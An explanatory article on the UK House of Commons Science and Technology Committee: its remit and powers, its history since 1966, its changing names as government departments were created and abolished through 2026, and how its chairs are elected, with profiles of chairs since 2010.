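# The House of Commons science committee: its history, remit and chairs

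## What a select committee does and how the science committee was set up

The Science and Technology Committee is a select committee of the House of Commons, the elected chamber of the United Kingdom Parliament. A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs whom the House appoints to inquire into a subject and report on it. According to the committee's page on the UK Parliament website, *Science and Technology Committee (Commons)*, it examines the "expenditure, administration and policy" of the Government Office for Science and associated public bodies, as well as science and technology policy across government. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) supports the Government Chief Scientific Adviser and promotes the use of scientific evidence in all departments. Because the office is small, most of the committee's work is on policy across government.

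From April 2023 until September 2026, the committee was called the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee and examined a full department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Markson reported in *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026) that Andy Burnham announced the break-up of DSIT in one of his first moves as Prime Minister. The committee then returned to its older name. The House of Lords has a separate Science and Technology Committee, which exists because of a decision the Commons took in 1979.

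### Members, remit and powers

The committee has eleven members, all backbenchers, meaning MPs who hold no government post. The parties share the seats roughly in proportion to their strength in the House. In November 2026 there were seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. MPs as a whole elect the chair, who is one of the eleven. Because the governing party normally has a majority on a committee, a report that criticises ministers usually needs votes from MPs in the ministers' own party.

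Standing Order No. 152, one of the permanent rules of the House, lists the departmental select committees in a table that pairs each with a department or office. Each committee examines the "expenditure, administration and policy" of its department and of the public bodies attached to it. In 2007, the *Thirteenth Report* of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee listed the bodies within that committee's remit, including the seven research councils, which fund much of British science, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. The weakness of the arrangement is that the remit is tied to a named office, so the House has to amend the table if a Prime Minister abolishes that office.

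Select committees can send for "persons, papers and records". The House used the same phrase when it set up its first science committee (Hansard, the official record of debates, 14 December 1966). Most witnesses come when invited. If somebody defies a formal summons, the committee can only report the matter to the House, which has not fined or imprisoned anyone for contempt in living memory. Committees can also appoint specialist advisers. The science committee has had a power of this kind since 1967, when an order under the Hansard heading *science and technology* allowed it to take on people "with technical or scientific knowledge".

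A select committee cannot order ministers to attend, although they are the people it most wants to question. In the late 1970s the Procedure Committee, which advises the House on its own rules, proposed that committees should be able to order ministers to give evidence and produce papers, and to claim time for a debate if a minister refused the papers. Norman St John-Stevas, then Leader of the House (the minister who manages government business in the Commons), rejected this in the debate of 25 June 1979. He argued, in Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1979), that only the House itself can order one of its members to attend, and he offered a pledge that every minister would co-operate. Eldon Griffiths, a Conservative backbencher, asked whether the word of "a finite Minister" could carry the same weight as a rule of the House. St John-Stevas thought practice mattered at least as much as formal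 rules. Ministers do now appear routinely, but they may still withhold information, provided they explain why.

A committee can publish its findings and expect an answer, but it cannot change the law, instruct a department or stop it from spending money.

### How an inquiry runs

An inquiry starts when the members agree on a subject in private. They can choose from a wide range of subjects, and UK Parliament's list of work by the *Science, Innovation and Technology Committee* for 2025 includes asteroids and planetary defence, food security, nuclear monitoring, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government research funder. The committee then publishes terms of reference, which are the questions it wants answered, and calls for written evidence by a deadline. Anyone may respond, and the committee publishes most of what it accepts.

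The committee then holds public hearings, which are filmed. Researchers, companies and campaigners tend to appear early and the responsible minister last, so that members can question the minister about what they have heard. Witnesses need not come from the office named in the committee's remit. Since the committee returned to its older name, they have included the minister for early education and the chief scientific adviser at the Department for Education. UK Parliament has listed nine current inquiries for the committee over the same period.

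The committee's staff then draft a report under the chair's direction, and the members go through it in private, paragraph by paragraph. They can propose amendments and vote on them, and the published minutes record the votes. Chairs generally try to get unanimous agreement, because a minister will find it harder to dismiss criticism that MPs of rival parties have all backed. Sometimes the chair presents the finished report in the Commons chamber, as Chi Onwurah, the present chair, did on 9 July 2026. Under the rules, which Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026) reproduces from the debate, she could speak for up to ten minutes without interruption, and other MPs then questioned her rather than the minister.

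The government is expected to reply to a committee's report within two months, and it normally responds to each recommendation in turn. The deadline is a convention, and a department that misses it faces no penalty.

Much of the committee's work never becomes a report. A hearing followed by letters is quicker and can serve just as well when the question is narrow. On 4 March 2026 the head of the Science and Technology Facilities Council, which pays for large research facilities, gave evidence to the committee. On 12 March Onwurah wrote to the science minister and the head of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the council's parent body, with questions about the council's cost pressures. They replied jointly in UKRI's *19 March 2026* (2026), fifteen days after the hearing.

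Committees also hold pre-appointment hearings for certain public posts, in which they question the department's preferred candidate in public and then report on whether that person is suitable. The minister can still appoint the candidate against the committee's advice. The science committee held a hearing in March 2025 for the chair of Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency. The Cabinet Office's *Pre-appointment scrutiny by House of Commons select committees* (2013, last updated in August 2026) sets out the guidance that departments follow and lists every post that requires a hearing. To qualify, a post must involve regulating the government's actions, protecting the public's rights in dealings with government, or leading a body with a major impact on public life whose credibility depends on independence from ministers.

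The Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons select committees, is now reviewing those criteria along with the "core tasks" of all select committees, which it first agreed in 2002. The tasks include examining a department's policies, spending, draft legislation and senior appointments. On 15 September 2026 the committee announced an inquiry into whether they are still the right ones, led by Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. In its call for evidence, *Purpose, policy, pounds and pressures* (UK Parliament, 2026), the committee asks whether select committees should do more on public finances and long-term strategy, and whether witnesses from the public have enough legal protection to speak freely. It also asks whether more appointments need a hearing, and raises the case of Peter Mandelson, who became ambassador to the United States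 without one.

### The first committee, 1966 to 1979

Systematic scrutiny of this sort is fairly new. According to PSA Parliaments' *alternative view of select committee reform* (2018), only about 200 MPs sat on select committees in the late 1950s, and investigative committees met less than once per sitting day. Richard Crossman, Leader of the House in Harold Wilson's Labour government, began to change this in the mid-1960s by setting up a few "specialist" committees, including one on science.

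Lord Shackleton later credited the idea for a science committee to the Parliamentary and Scientific Committee, an unofficial group that brought MPs and peers together with scientists. Both front benches agreed to the idea, but nothing happened for months. In Hansard for 1 November 1966, Edward Heath, the Conservative leader, complained that he had given the Opposition's consent more than six months earlier. In Hansard for 2 November 1966, the Labour MP Arthur Palmer pressed Crossman to proceed, and Crossman replied that he would rather settle the whole question of specialist committees at once than bit by bit.

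The House appointed the committee on 14 December 1966 "to consider Science and Technology and to report thereon this Session". The order named no department, so members could follow a subject into any government department, which no later Commons committee on science has had the formal right to do. At first, however, the committee lasted only as long as the House kept renewing it. Hansard for 13 November 1973 records one reappointment, with fourteen members. The House did not make the committee more permanent until November 1974, when it made the appointment a standing order. The committee reprinted the 1974 orders two years later.

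Modern online records of this period are unreliable. UK Parliament's database entry for the *Science, Innovation and Technology Committee* gives a start date of 1 November 1978, almost twelve years too late. The last session before the 1979 election opened that day, so the date probably marks where data entry began. Lists of chairs that start with Palmer in 1978 also begin too late, since he was the committee's first chair, in 1966. Airey Neave, a Conservative, was in the chair on 3 May 1971, when the committee took evidence on the research councils from Margaret Thatcher, then Education Secretary; the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *HC Select Committee [Science and Technology]* (1971) reproduces the minutes. He was still chair on 22 January 1973, when Hansard records him opening a debate on four of the committee's reports. Palmer was chair again by the end of the decade.

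### Why the 1979 reform left science out

The departmental system came from a 1978 report by the Procedure Committee, which one member said had taken more than two years' work (Hansard, 19 February 1979). The new Conservative government took up much of the report within seven weeks of winning office. On 25 June 1979 the House voted by 248 to 12 to create committees that matched government departments (UK Parliament, *Thirty years of departmental select committees*, 2009). One of these committees covered education, science and the arts.

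The omission of a separate science committee was deliberate, and St John-Stevas explained why during the debate. He said that keeping the old subject committees alongside the new ones would cause confusion, duplicated effort and needless cost. The Procedure Committee had seen arguments on both sides and concluded that MPs should examine scientific questions as part of each department's policy. He added that much of the old science committee's most important work had belonged to a single department, Energy. Each new committee would cover the science in its own field, and the one for Education, Science and Arts would take a particular interest in research.

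Ian Lloyd, a Conservative member of the science committee, proposed an amendment to remove "Science" from the education committee's title, as a step towards keeping the science committee. MPs rejected it by 201 votes to 57, after one in the morning. Lloyd and Palmer, a Labour MP, counted the votes in favour.

St John-Stevas had a fair point about energy, but it did not apply to the subjects that had made a separate committee useful. Shackleton gave a good example in the Lords (Hansard, 11 December 1979). When the Commons committee was abolished, it was partway through an inquiry into recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from different organisms. At least six departments had an interest in the subject, and no departmental committee could claim it. Shackleton was asking the Lords to set up their own science committee, explicitly to fill the gap. They had the staff for only one new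 committee and chose science over a rival plan for one on legislation. The Lords appointed the committee on 23 January 1980 (Hansard, same date) and gave it the open remit that the Commons had just given up.

### The return of a science committee in 1992

Complaints in the Commons continued through the 1980s. In 1987 the Conservative MP Roger Sims told the Leader of the House that the education committee was too burdened to give science proper attention. The reply, in Hansard for 16 November 1987, was that the House had disbanded the old science committee as part of the 1979 changes. Michael Clark, who later chaired the science committee, remembered the combined committee as one in which "education was writ large and science was writ small".

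In 1990 the Procedure Committee changed its mind. It said science and technology was "too important a matter to be absent from the agenda" of the Commons, a line quoted in Geoffrey Pattie's motion *Joint Committee On Science And Technology* (1990). The committee suggested either a joint committee with the Lords or two more members for the education committee, with power to form a science sub-committee. The House chose the second option in July 1991.

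A reorganisation of government overtook that compromise within a year. After the 1992 election, John Major created an Office of Science and Technology inside the Cabinet Office, under a cabinet minister, William Waldegrave. In May, 194 MPs signed Gerard Vaughan's one-sentence motion, *Select Committee On Science And Technology* (1992), calling for a committee "to consider science and technology", almost the same remit as in 1966. Hansard for 11 June 1992 records Waldegrave saying that select committees were a matter for the House and not the Government. On 30 June, Tony Newton, the Government's Leader of the House, moved the motion that created the science committee.

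The new committee differed from the one Vaughan's supporters had asked for. The order added a Science and Technology Committee to the table of departmental committees. It would examine the Office of Science and Technology and have at most eleven members, with a quorum of three. In the debate, which Hansard prints under *departmental select committees*, Newton explained that he could have handed the new office to the Treasury and Civil Service Committee but thought that committee was busy enough. The general rule was that committees should shadow departments, so the creation of a science office allowed for a science committee. That evening the House also abolished the Energy Committee because the Department of Energy no longer existed, although 88 MPs had signed a motion to keep the committee.

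Most government science took place outside the Office of Science and Technology, in departments including Defence and Health. Tam Dalyell, who had sat on the 1966 committee, asked whether the new committee would have authority to examine that work too. Newton answered that its remit was the work of the Office of Science and Technology. Dalyell said a committee confined in that way would be "a sham". Jeremy Bray, another Labour MP, was more hopeful. He noted that under Erskine May, the standard guide to parliamentary practice, each committee interprets its own terms of reference. Since the office was responsible for government policy on science as a whole, he argued, the committee could call officials from any department that did research. On BSE, the cattle disease, he expected the Agriculture Committee to deal with the minister while the science committee set out the evidence on how the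 disease was spreading.

The first inquiry examined the policy and organisation of the Office of Science and Technology. The government replied to its report through a White Paper on science strategy, *Realising our Potential*, as Waldegrave confirmed on 26 May 1993 (Hansard). MPs debated the two documents together the following month (Hansard, *Science, Engineering And Technology*, 1993). Over time, the committee settled the argument in Bray's favour by acting on his reading. By 2007 its recent inquiries had covered the classification of illegal drugs, the technology behind identity cards and performance enhancement in sport, none of which were the science office's responsibility.

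## How the remit has changed with government departments since 2007

A Prime Minister can create, merge or abolish government departments without asking the House of Commons. These "machinery of government changes" do not automatically alter select committees, whose names and remits change only when the House amends Standing Order No. 152. The Hansard Society's *What happens to Select Committees when Government Departments change?* explains that the government tables the motion to amend the order, with no deadline for doing so, and in practice decides what goes into it, although MPs can propose amendments. Every department must have a committee to examine it, but the House may also keep other committees, and a separate science committee has twice depended on that freedom.

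When the government creates a new department, the House can either add a new committee to the table, appoint its members and elect a chair, or convert an existing committee. In a conversion, MPs agree that "all proceedings of the House" concerning the old committee, including the election of its chair, apply to the committee under its new name, so the chair and members stay in place. A chair whose committee is abolished loses the post and the extra salary, and creating a new committee can start a dispute about which party should chair it.

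The science committee has changed four times since 2007:

| Period | Name of the committee | What it formally examined |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 to November 2007 | Science and Technology | Office of Science and Technology (Office of Science and Innovation from 2006) |
| November 2007 to September 2009 | Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills | Department for Innovation, Universities and Skills |
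| October 2009 to April 2023 | Science and Technology | Government Office for Science |
| April 2023 to September 2026 | Science, Innovation and Technology | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Since September 2026 | Science and Technology | Government Office for Science |

### Abolition and return, 2007 to 2009

Gordon Brown became Prime Minister in June 2007 and immediately created a Department for Innovation, Universities and Skills. It took over research from the trade department and universities from the education department. In November the Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee replaced the Science and Technology Committee.

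On paper, the new committee was stronger than the old one. It could question a Secretary of State and scrutinise a budget that covered universities and adult training as well as research. But science was now one subject among several, as it had been under the education committee before 1992.

The department lasted two years. In June 2009 Brown merged it with the business department to form the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills. The House turned the existing business committee into a committee for the merged department, but the Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee asked for a separate science committee as well. The House approved this on 25 June, and the Science and Technology Committee returned on 1 October.

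The restored science committee's formal remit was now GO-Science, a small office inside the new business department. The business committee examined the department as a whole. The research councils, which the science committee had counted among the bodies it covered in 2007, received their money from the department, not GO-Science. On a strict reading of its remit, the restored committee had less to examine than the one Tam Dalyell had called a sham in 1992.

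In practice, the committee worked much more widely. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Role*, a short official history, says that the committee in those years scrutinised science policy across departments, with a "specific remit" over GO-Science.

The science committee kept the same name and formal remit for thirteen and a half years. In 2016 the government merged most of the business department with the Department of Energy and Climate Change, and the House abolished the energy committee, as it had abolished an earlier one in 1992. The science committee needed no new remit because GO-Science continued as part of the merged department.

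### A full department to examine, 2023 to 2026

Rishi Sunak created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in February 2023. It combined parts of the business department, including the Government Office for Science, with the digital side of the culture department. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a commentary for the Institute for Government think tank, Dunlop says Sunak wanted to make the United Kingdom a "science and technology superpower" by 2030.

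The House changed the science committee's remit to match, replacing the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The committee kept its members and chair. The same reorganisation merged the Department for International Trade with part of the business department, so the House abolished the International Trade Committee.

The committee could now question a Secretary of State and the department's most senior official about anything the department did, without first choosing a subject. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024) records 47 questions to Peter Kyle and Sarah Munby on 3 December 2024, and its *Oral evidence* (2026) records 105 to their successors, Liz Kendall and Emran Mian, on 8 July 2026. A committee that examines only GO-Science has no Secretary of State of its own to question like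 this.

The committee could also examine how DSIT was organised. After Labour won the 2024 election, the government moved the Government Digital Service, which builds and runs online public services, from the Cabinet Office to DSIT. BCS, the professional body for computing, records the move in *all change in government departments for the tech sector*. The committee later concluded that delays caused by the move, together with shifting priorities, had "hamstrung" the government's plans for digital services. Trendall (2026) reported in *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* that the committee thought the service should have stayed in the Cabinet Office. The committee did not recommend moving the service back, because it considered another upheaval unrealistic at that stage of the parliament. It asked ministers to give the service clear political and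 technical leadership within DSIT.

The committee kept its wider interests when its remit grew. It still described its job as making sure that decisions across departments rested on sound scientific evidence, and in 2025 it was looking at food security and asteroids. The main drawback of the larger remit was the pressure on time, since members had to fit a department's spending, staffing and public bodies into the same weekly meetings.

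### The break-up of DSIT in 2026

Less than a fortnight after Kendall's appearance, Andy Burnham became Prime Minister and announced that he was abolishing her department. On 22 July, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) set out where the department's responsibilities would go. The Cabinet Office would take AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models. Research and innovation would go to an enlarged business department, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). The culture department would take online safety, telecoms and the Government Digital Service, which was moving for the second time in two years. The committee had said the digital service belonged in the Cabinet Office.

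The government argued that technology and innovation underpin all industry and public services, so they should not have their own department. Norman St John-Stevas had used similar reasoning against a separate science committee in 1979. Peers were unconvinced, and one called the reorganisation a "phenomenal waste of time", according to City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’: Burnham slammed over plans to dismantle tech department*.

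Onwurah, herself a Labour MP, supported the aim of spreading science and technology through government but doubted the method. She warned of "fragmenting these vital policy areas" and of "overloading" departments that might lack the capacity for them. She also expected the move to take time and money from policy work in fields that change quickly.

In early August, Onwurah wrote to the three Secretaries of State inheriting DSIT's work. According to Markson, she asked whether a list of staff transfers in the press was accurate, when the transfers would finish, and whether there would still be ministers dedicated to online safety and digital infrastructure. It was also unclear who the science minister was. Times Higher Education reported in *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026) that a Labour Party LinkedIn account had named Chris McDonald, but the department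 repeatedly declined to confirm it. Onwurah cited funding cuts at the Jodrell Bank radio observatory as a case where somebody needed to be accountable.

Onwurah had asked for an answer by 21 August. The ministers' joint reply, in the Science and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026), is dated 8 September. DSIT had been abolished seven weeks earlier, but it was still not settled which departments would take on a small number of its policy areas and corporate functions. Ministers expected to finish the transfers by the end of the month, according to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026). They also said that the Cabinet Office would lead on AI strategy while BIST kept AI policy on growth, innovation and infrastructure. This bears out part of Onwurah's warning, since two departments were now in charge of AI.

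Onwurah had been assured that the committee's work would continue, but it could not keep examining a department that no longer existed. On 13 September Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) reported that MPs would amend the standing orders the next day. The Business and Trade Committee would become the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee and take the lead on BIST and its public bodies. The science committee would again have GO-Science as its only official remit. This was close to a repeat of 2009, when a science department was also merged into the business department.

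Wikipedia's article on the committee wrongly says that it now examines BIST. The mistake is understandable because BIST has "science" in its title, but the committee's own description of its remit does not mention BIST.

On 15 September, the day after the planned vote, the committee held a hearing on the abolition of DSIT. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) lists six witnesses, none of them from the government. Alex Thomas of the Institute for Government appeared with Simon Kaye of Re:State, another think tank. Alicia Greated of the Campaign for Science and Engineering, which lobbies for research, appeared with Paul Nurse, president of the Royal Society. The last two came from the Tony Blair Institute and the Startup Coalition. The committee planned to ask what dividing DSIT's work among several departments would mean, and how this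 might affect AI policy and UKRI, the main public funder of research.

Two of these organisations had already taken positions. Dunlop, writing for the Institute for Government, called the abolition a mistake. She conceded that DSIT had struggled at first to influence other departments, but thought Burnham should have given it more backing. She wrote that reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost productivity, and that DSIT had only just recovered from the last one. She also doubted that moving AI to the centre of government would speed up its use in public services, because the Government Digital Service had struggled to bring about digital change when it was in the Cabinet Office.

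Nurse was less hostile. In the Royal Society's July statement, *Changes to government science department*, he accepted that the Prime Minister understood the value of science and asked that science be "in no way a junior partner" in the new department.

### A department to hold to account, or freedom to range

The case for a departmental remit is that it gives a committee a recognised claim on a department's ministers, accounts and public bodies, so somebody has to answer to it. The science committee now has that claim only over GO-Science, and other committees are active in the areas it used to cover. On 4 September Onwurah wrote to the AI minister about a possible conflict of interest at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Three days later the Business and Trade Committee (2026) pressed the AI Security Institute for a meeting it had first requested in July. The institute was moving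 to the Cabinet Office, a department neither committee examined. The reorganisation may explain the delay, but a public body can more easily put committees off when several are interested and none is clearly in charge.

Supporters of a cross-government remit can cite Lord Shackleton's point from 1979 that science does not fit inside one department. After the break-up of DSIT, a committee tied to BIST would not cover online safety or most of AI strategy. There is also no group of ministers responsible for overseeing science across departments. Burnham cut the number of Cabinet committees and sub-committees, in which ministers take collective decisions, from twelve to seven, and Research Agenda noted that none of those left has a specific brief for science or technology.

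The committee that examined Brown's department lasted less than two years, and the one that examined DSIT lasted about three and a half. The remit over GO-Science lasted more than thirteen years because it did not depend on a department that a Prime Minister might want to redesign. Abolishing a department also disrupts unfinished work. The committee had told DSIT how to run the Government Digital Service, and within weeks another department was responsible for it.

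The remit affects who is obliged to reply to the committee more than what the committee can ask about. So far, departments outside its formal remit have continued to reply. In early November 2026, UK Parliament listed three letters to the committee on subjects that do not belong to GO-Science. One was a joint letter from the Cabinet Office, BIST, the health department and the culture department, following up the committee's questions about the reorganisation. The others were from a health minister about Palantir, an American data company, and from the science minister about the law on designs.

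This co-operation is voluntary. A minister who wanted to avoid the committee could point to the standing order, as Tony Newton did when Dalyell questioned him in 1992. The risk is probably greatest over the research budget, because it belongs to BIST, which has its own committee. The cross-government remit still seems better for a science committee. The committee gives up a formal claim on one department, but it can keep following a subject when the Prime Minister moves it to another department.

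### The Research England hearing

An appointment in November 2026 shows how the committee works under the restored remit. Research England, part of UKRI, gives English universities block grants for research. UKRI's *Preferred candidate named for Research England Executive Chair* announced that the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, had chosen Christopher Smith, the head of the Arts and Humanities Research Council, as his preferred candidate to run it. The post required a pre-appointment hearing.

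When the science committee questioned the candidate to chair Innovate UK in March 2025, UKRI came under DSIT and so fell within the committee's formal remit. By November 2026 UKRI was outside that remit, but the science committee still held the Research England hearing. On the standing order alone, the BIST Committee had the better claim to hold that hearing, because a BIST minister had picked the candidate and BIST oversees UKRI.

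The committee was continuing its work on the subject, having taken evidence on how the government funds research a week earlier, on 17 November, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Scientific research funding* (2026). In his written answers, Smith saw an "overarching risk" that Research England would fail to justify its role. That could upset the balance of the "dual support" system, in which universities receive block grants from Research England and compete for project money from the research councils. He thought the future of the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of university research, needed more political clarity. He also said that Research England had no legal power to compensate for the failure of a university, although UKRI had obligations to research students.

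The committee endorsed Christopher Smith as the next chair of Research England. Onwurah called him a "calm and considered voice" (Salmon, 2026, *Science committee endorses Christopher Smith for next chair of Research England*). The committee urged him to challenge consensus where necessary, and said it looked forward to scrutinising how he handled artificial intelligence, science communication and pressure on funding.

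## How the chair is chosen, and the six chairs since 2010

The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, signs its letters and announces its verdicts. She was chosen in a vote open to MPs from all parties. The House of Commons has elected most select committee chairs this way, by secret ballot, since 2010. Before that, each committee chose a chair from its own members, usually the person preferred by the party whips, the MPs who organise each party's votes. From 1992, the science committee's chairs under the old system were Giles Shaw and Michael Clark, both Conservatives, Ian Gibson of Labour and Phil Willis, a Liberal Democrat.

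### How the whips lost control of the choice

The House of Commons Reform Committee's *Rebuilding the House* (2009) describes the old system, in which the parties negotiated privately over which of them would hold each chair. The whips then put forward the committee members and told them whom they were expected to elect. Members could sometimes resist. On a typical committee in the 1992 parliament, with six government MPs and five others, the five could join with any one of the six to make that person chair. The Employment Committee replaced its returning chair with another member of the same party.

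In 2001 Labour's whips left two experienced chairs, Gwyneth Dunwoody and Donald Anderson, off the lists of members for their old committees. Meg Russell, then working for the Leader of the House, recalled in the Procedure Committee's *Elections within the House of Commons* (2025) that "all hell broke loose" when Labour MPs saw the names. The House rejected the lists, but in May 2002 it narrowly voted down a plan to take nominations away from the whips.

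Reform came only after the scandal over MPs' expenses in 2009. Gordon Brown agreed to a special committee on how the House worked, known as the Wright Committee after its chair, the Labour MP Tony Wright. The committee argued that it should be "for the House and not for the Executive to choose" who scrutinises ministers. It objected to whips keeping awkward MPs off committees and offering chairs to former ministers as a consolation prize.

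The House of Commons Reform Committee considered four arrangements, including one in which each party would elect its members and those members would then choose a chair by secret ballot. It preferred that the whole House elect the chair first and the parties then elect the other members. This carried the risk that chairs might lack their committee's confidence and that a governing party with a majority could decide every contest, but the chair could claim to speak for the House. According to UK Parliament's *MPs vote for Commons reform* (2010), MPs approved the change in March 2010, in time for the general election that May.

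### How the election works

After a general election, the Speaker tells each party how many chairs it is due, roughly in proportion to its seats. The whips then negotiate which party gets which committee, and the House approves the result. The Institute for Government's *Election of select committee chairs and members in the House of Commons* says that in 2024 Labour received 18 chairs, the Conservatives five and the Liberal Democrats three. Only MPs from the allotted party can stand, so the negotiations decide which party will chair the science committee before MPs vote for a candidate.

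A candidate needs signatures from 15 MPs in their own party, or from 10 per cent of the party's MPs if that is fewer, and cannot stand for two chairs at once. If only one person is nominated, that person wins without a ballot. Otherwise every MP may vote, including ministers, although the Wright Committee hoped that ministers and opposition spokespeople would abstain in the election for the committee covering their own department.

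Voters rank as many candidates as they like. Under UK Parliament's *Election of select committee chairs* (2010), a candidate with more than half of the first preferences is elected. If nobody has that many, the candidate with the fewest drops out and those votes pass to the voters' next choices. Russell, who advised the Wright Committee, told the Procedure Committee that this system was chosen because a simple count of first choices in a crowded field might elect somebody with a quarter of the vote.

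Many chairs are elected unopposed. The Institute for Government counted 11 in 2015, 17 in 2017 and 13 in 2020. Small parties may agree on a candidate internally. Stephen Holden Bates, a political scientist at the University of Birmingham, told the Procedure Committee that he thought no Liberal Democrat chair had faced a contest since 2010.

The whips have also kept some influence. At the same hearing John Lamont, a Conservative MP, described rumours that Labour had promised chairs to shadow ministers who did not get government jobs in 2024. Gavin Williamson, a former Conservative chief whip, said that governments encourage their MPs to vote for the weakest opposition candidate. Russell thought this too cynical, and Holden Bates said that many opposition chairs in the previous parliament had gone on to their party's front bench, which suggests their leaders did not think they were weak. He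 had also heard of a candidate who lost despite the whips' support. The secret ballot makes such defeats easier because whips cannot check how MPs voted.

An elected chair serves until the end of the parliament and can hold the post for up to two parliaments or eight continuous years, whichever is longer. A chair who becomes a minister or opposition spokesperson resigns, and the House holds a by-election. In September 2026, for example, four candidates stood for chair of the Justice Committee (UK Parliament, *Catherine Atkinson elected Chair of the Justice Committee*, 2026).

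### What a chair can and cannot do alone

Election gave chairs more standing but hardly any new powers. The Modernisation Committee's *Acting Select Committee Chairs* (2026) says that chairs have "few formal powers" beyond running meetings and casting the deciding vote in a tie. They do not vote otherwise, so the present science committee, which has seven Labour members including its chair, Onwurah, normally has six Labour votes and four from other parties. A chair cannot open an inquiry, summon a witness or publish a report without the committee's agreement.

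The chair is influential because they do much of the committee's work between meetings. The chair proposes subjects, directs the drafting of reports, signs letters to ministers and speaks to the press. The chair also sits on the Liaison Committee, which questions the Prime Minister in public. Research by the Institute for Government found that the chair affects a committee's impact more than anything else.

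Holden Bates told the Procedure Committee that committees have received more news coverage since the elections began, and that women are no longer under-represented among chairs. The science committee had only male chairs before 2010 and has had two women among the six since. Members who lose confidence in a chair can force a change, but the motion needs ten sitting days' notice and support from more than one party.

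### New rules in 2026

The 2024 elections persuaded MPs that campaigning had become excessive. The 335 new MPs did not know the candidates, and the summer recess stretched the campaign to 43 days. Cat Smith, the chair of the Procedure Committee, said some members had struggled to open their office doors without falling over a pile of leaflets. The committee's *Elections within the House of Commons* (2026) recommended banning paper leaflets and limiting campaigns to 14 days where practicable.

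On 28 April 2026 the House endorsed rules for candidates, which Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces with the debate. Candidates may not print their own campaign material or send mass emails and messages. They may campaign only between 8am and 8pm on weekdays, and not during a recess or beside the polling place on polling day. Breaking the rules carries no penalty, although they include a warning that voters will "take a dim view" of anyone who does. Parliament's staff have also agreed to trial short candidate videos in by-elections, according to a letter from the House Administration (2026).

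On the same evening MPs extended the time chairs have to present a report to the House from five sitting days after publication to ten. In July the Modernisation Committee set out a scheme for acting chairs, who would take over with full powers for between one and seven months if a chair was ill or on parental leave. The scheme does not cover chairs who leave to become ministers, which is how the science committee has twice lost its chair.

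### The six chairs

**Andrew Miller** (Labour, June 2010 to March 2015) was the first chair the whole House elected. Parallel Parliament's *Select Committees* (2010) shows that the parties had allotted the committee to Labour, then newly in opposition. Miller had been a laboratory technician and a trade union official before he entered Parliament in 1992. In 2011 the committee examined the government's decision to close the Forensic Science Service, the state-owned company that analysed evidence for the police. It found that ministers had not thought enough about the effect on research and the courts, and asked for more time. The government closed the service in March 2012 as planned. The committee's July 2011 report on peer review found the oversight of research integrity in Britain unsatisfactory, and the committee later returned to the subject. Miller left Parliament at the 2015 election.

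**Nicola Blackwood** (Conservative, June 2015 to July 2016) was the first woman to chair the committee. She had trained as a musician and entered Parliament in 2010, when she won her seat by 176 votes from Evan Harris, a Liberal Democrat who sat on both the science committee and the Wright Committee. In November 2015 the committee urged the government to protect the science budget and plan for higher national spending on research. Later that month George Osborne, the Chancellor, promised to protect the budget in real terms, although universities and scientific societies had also been lobbying for this. An inquiry into the Ebola epidemic in West Africa found that Britain had not been ready to start research early in the outbreak and lacked the capacity to make vaccines in an emergency. Blackwood left when Theresa May made her a health minister. The chair was then vacant from 19 July to 19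 October 2016, and Tania Mathias, a Conservative member who had worked as an NHS doctor, was acting chair.

**Stephen Metcalfe** (Conservative, October 2016 to May 2017) won the by-election for the chair. He had worked in his family's printing business and served on the committee under Miller. In November 2016, five months after the referendum on leaving the European Union, the committee asked ministers to guarantee that EU researchers already working in Britain could stay. The government would not guarantee the position of any EU citizens before negotiations began. The early election of 2017 ended Metcalfe's time as chair and cut short an inquiry into genomics, which the next committee took up. The parties then gave the chair to the Liberal Democrats, so Metcalfe could not stand again, but he returned to the committee as an ordinary member.

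**Norman Lamb** (Liberal Democrat, July 2017 to November 2019) was a solicitor who had been a health minister in the coalition government. Lamb was elected unopposed, if Holden Bates is right about Liberal Democrat chairs. His party had only twelve MPs, so there were few possible candidates. His best-known inquiry was on e-cigarettes. In its August 2018 report, the committee accepted an estimate that they were about 95 per cent less harmful than smoking, said that the NHS was overlooking them as a way to help people quit, and called for looser rules on advertising them and on licensing them as medicines. Ministers kept most of the restrictions, but in 2023 the government announced free vaping kits for up to a million smokers. Policy has since tightened because of concern about children vaping, and a ban on disposable vapes took effect in June 2025.

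Lamb's committee had a more direct effect on research integrity. In 2018 it recommended a national committee to check that universities were handling misconduct properly, and UKRI helped set one up in 2022. Lamb did not stand at the December 2019 election.

**Greg Clark** (Conservative, January 2020 to May 2024) was the most senior politician of the six. He had a doctorate in economics and had been science minister and then Business Secretary, until Boris Johnson dropped him from the cabinet in July 2019. He took the chair on 29 January 2020, two days before England confirmed its first cases of Covid-19, and the pandemic dominated his first two years. In October 2021 the committee published a joint report on it with the Health and Social Care Committee, chaired by Jeremy Hunt, another former Conservative cabinet minister. The report called the early decisions on lockdown and social distancing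 one of the most important public health failures in British history. It blamed scientific advisers as well as ministers for accepting too readily that the virus could only be slowed. It also praised the vaccine programme as one of the most effective initiatives in the history of British science and public administration. In November 2025 the official Covid-19 inquiry similarly described the response in the first months as "too little, too late".

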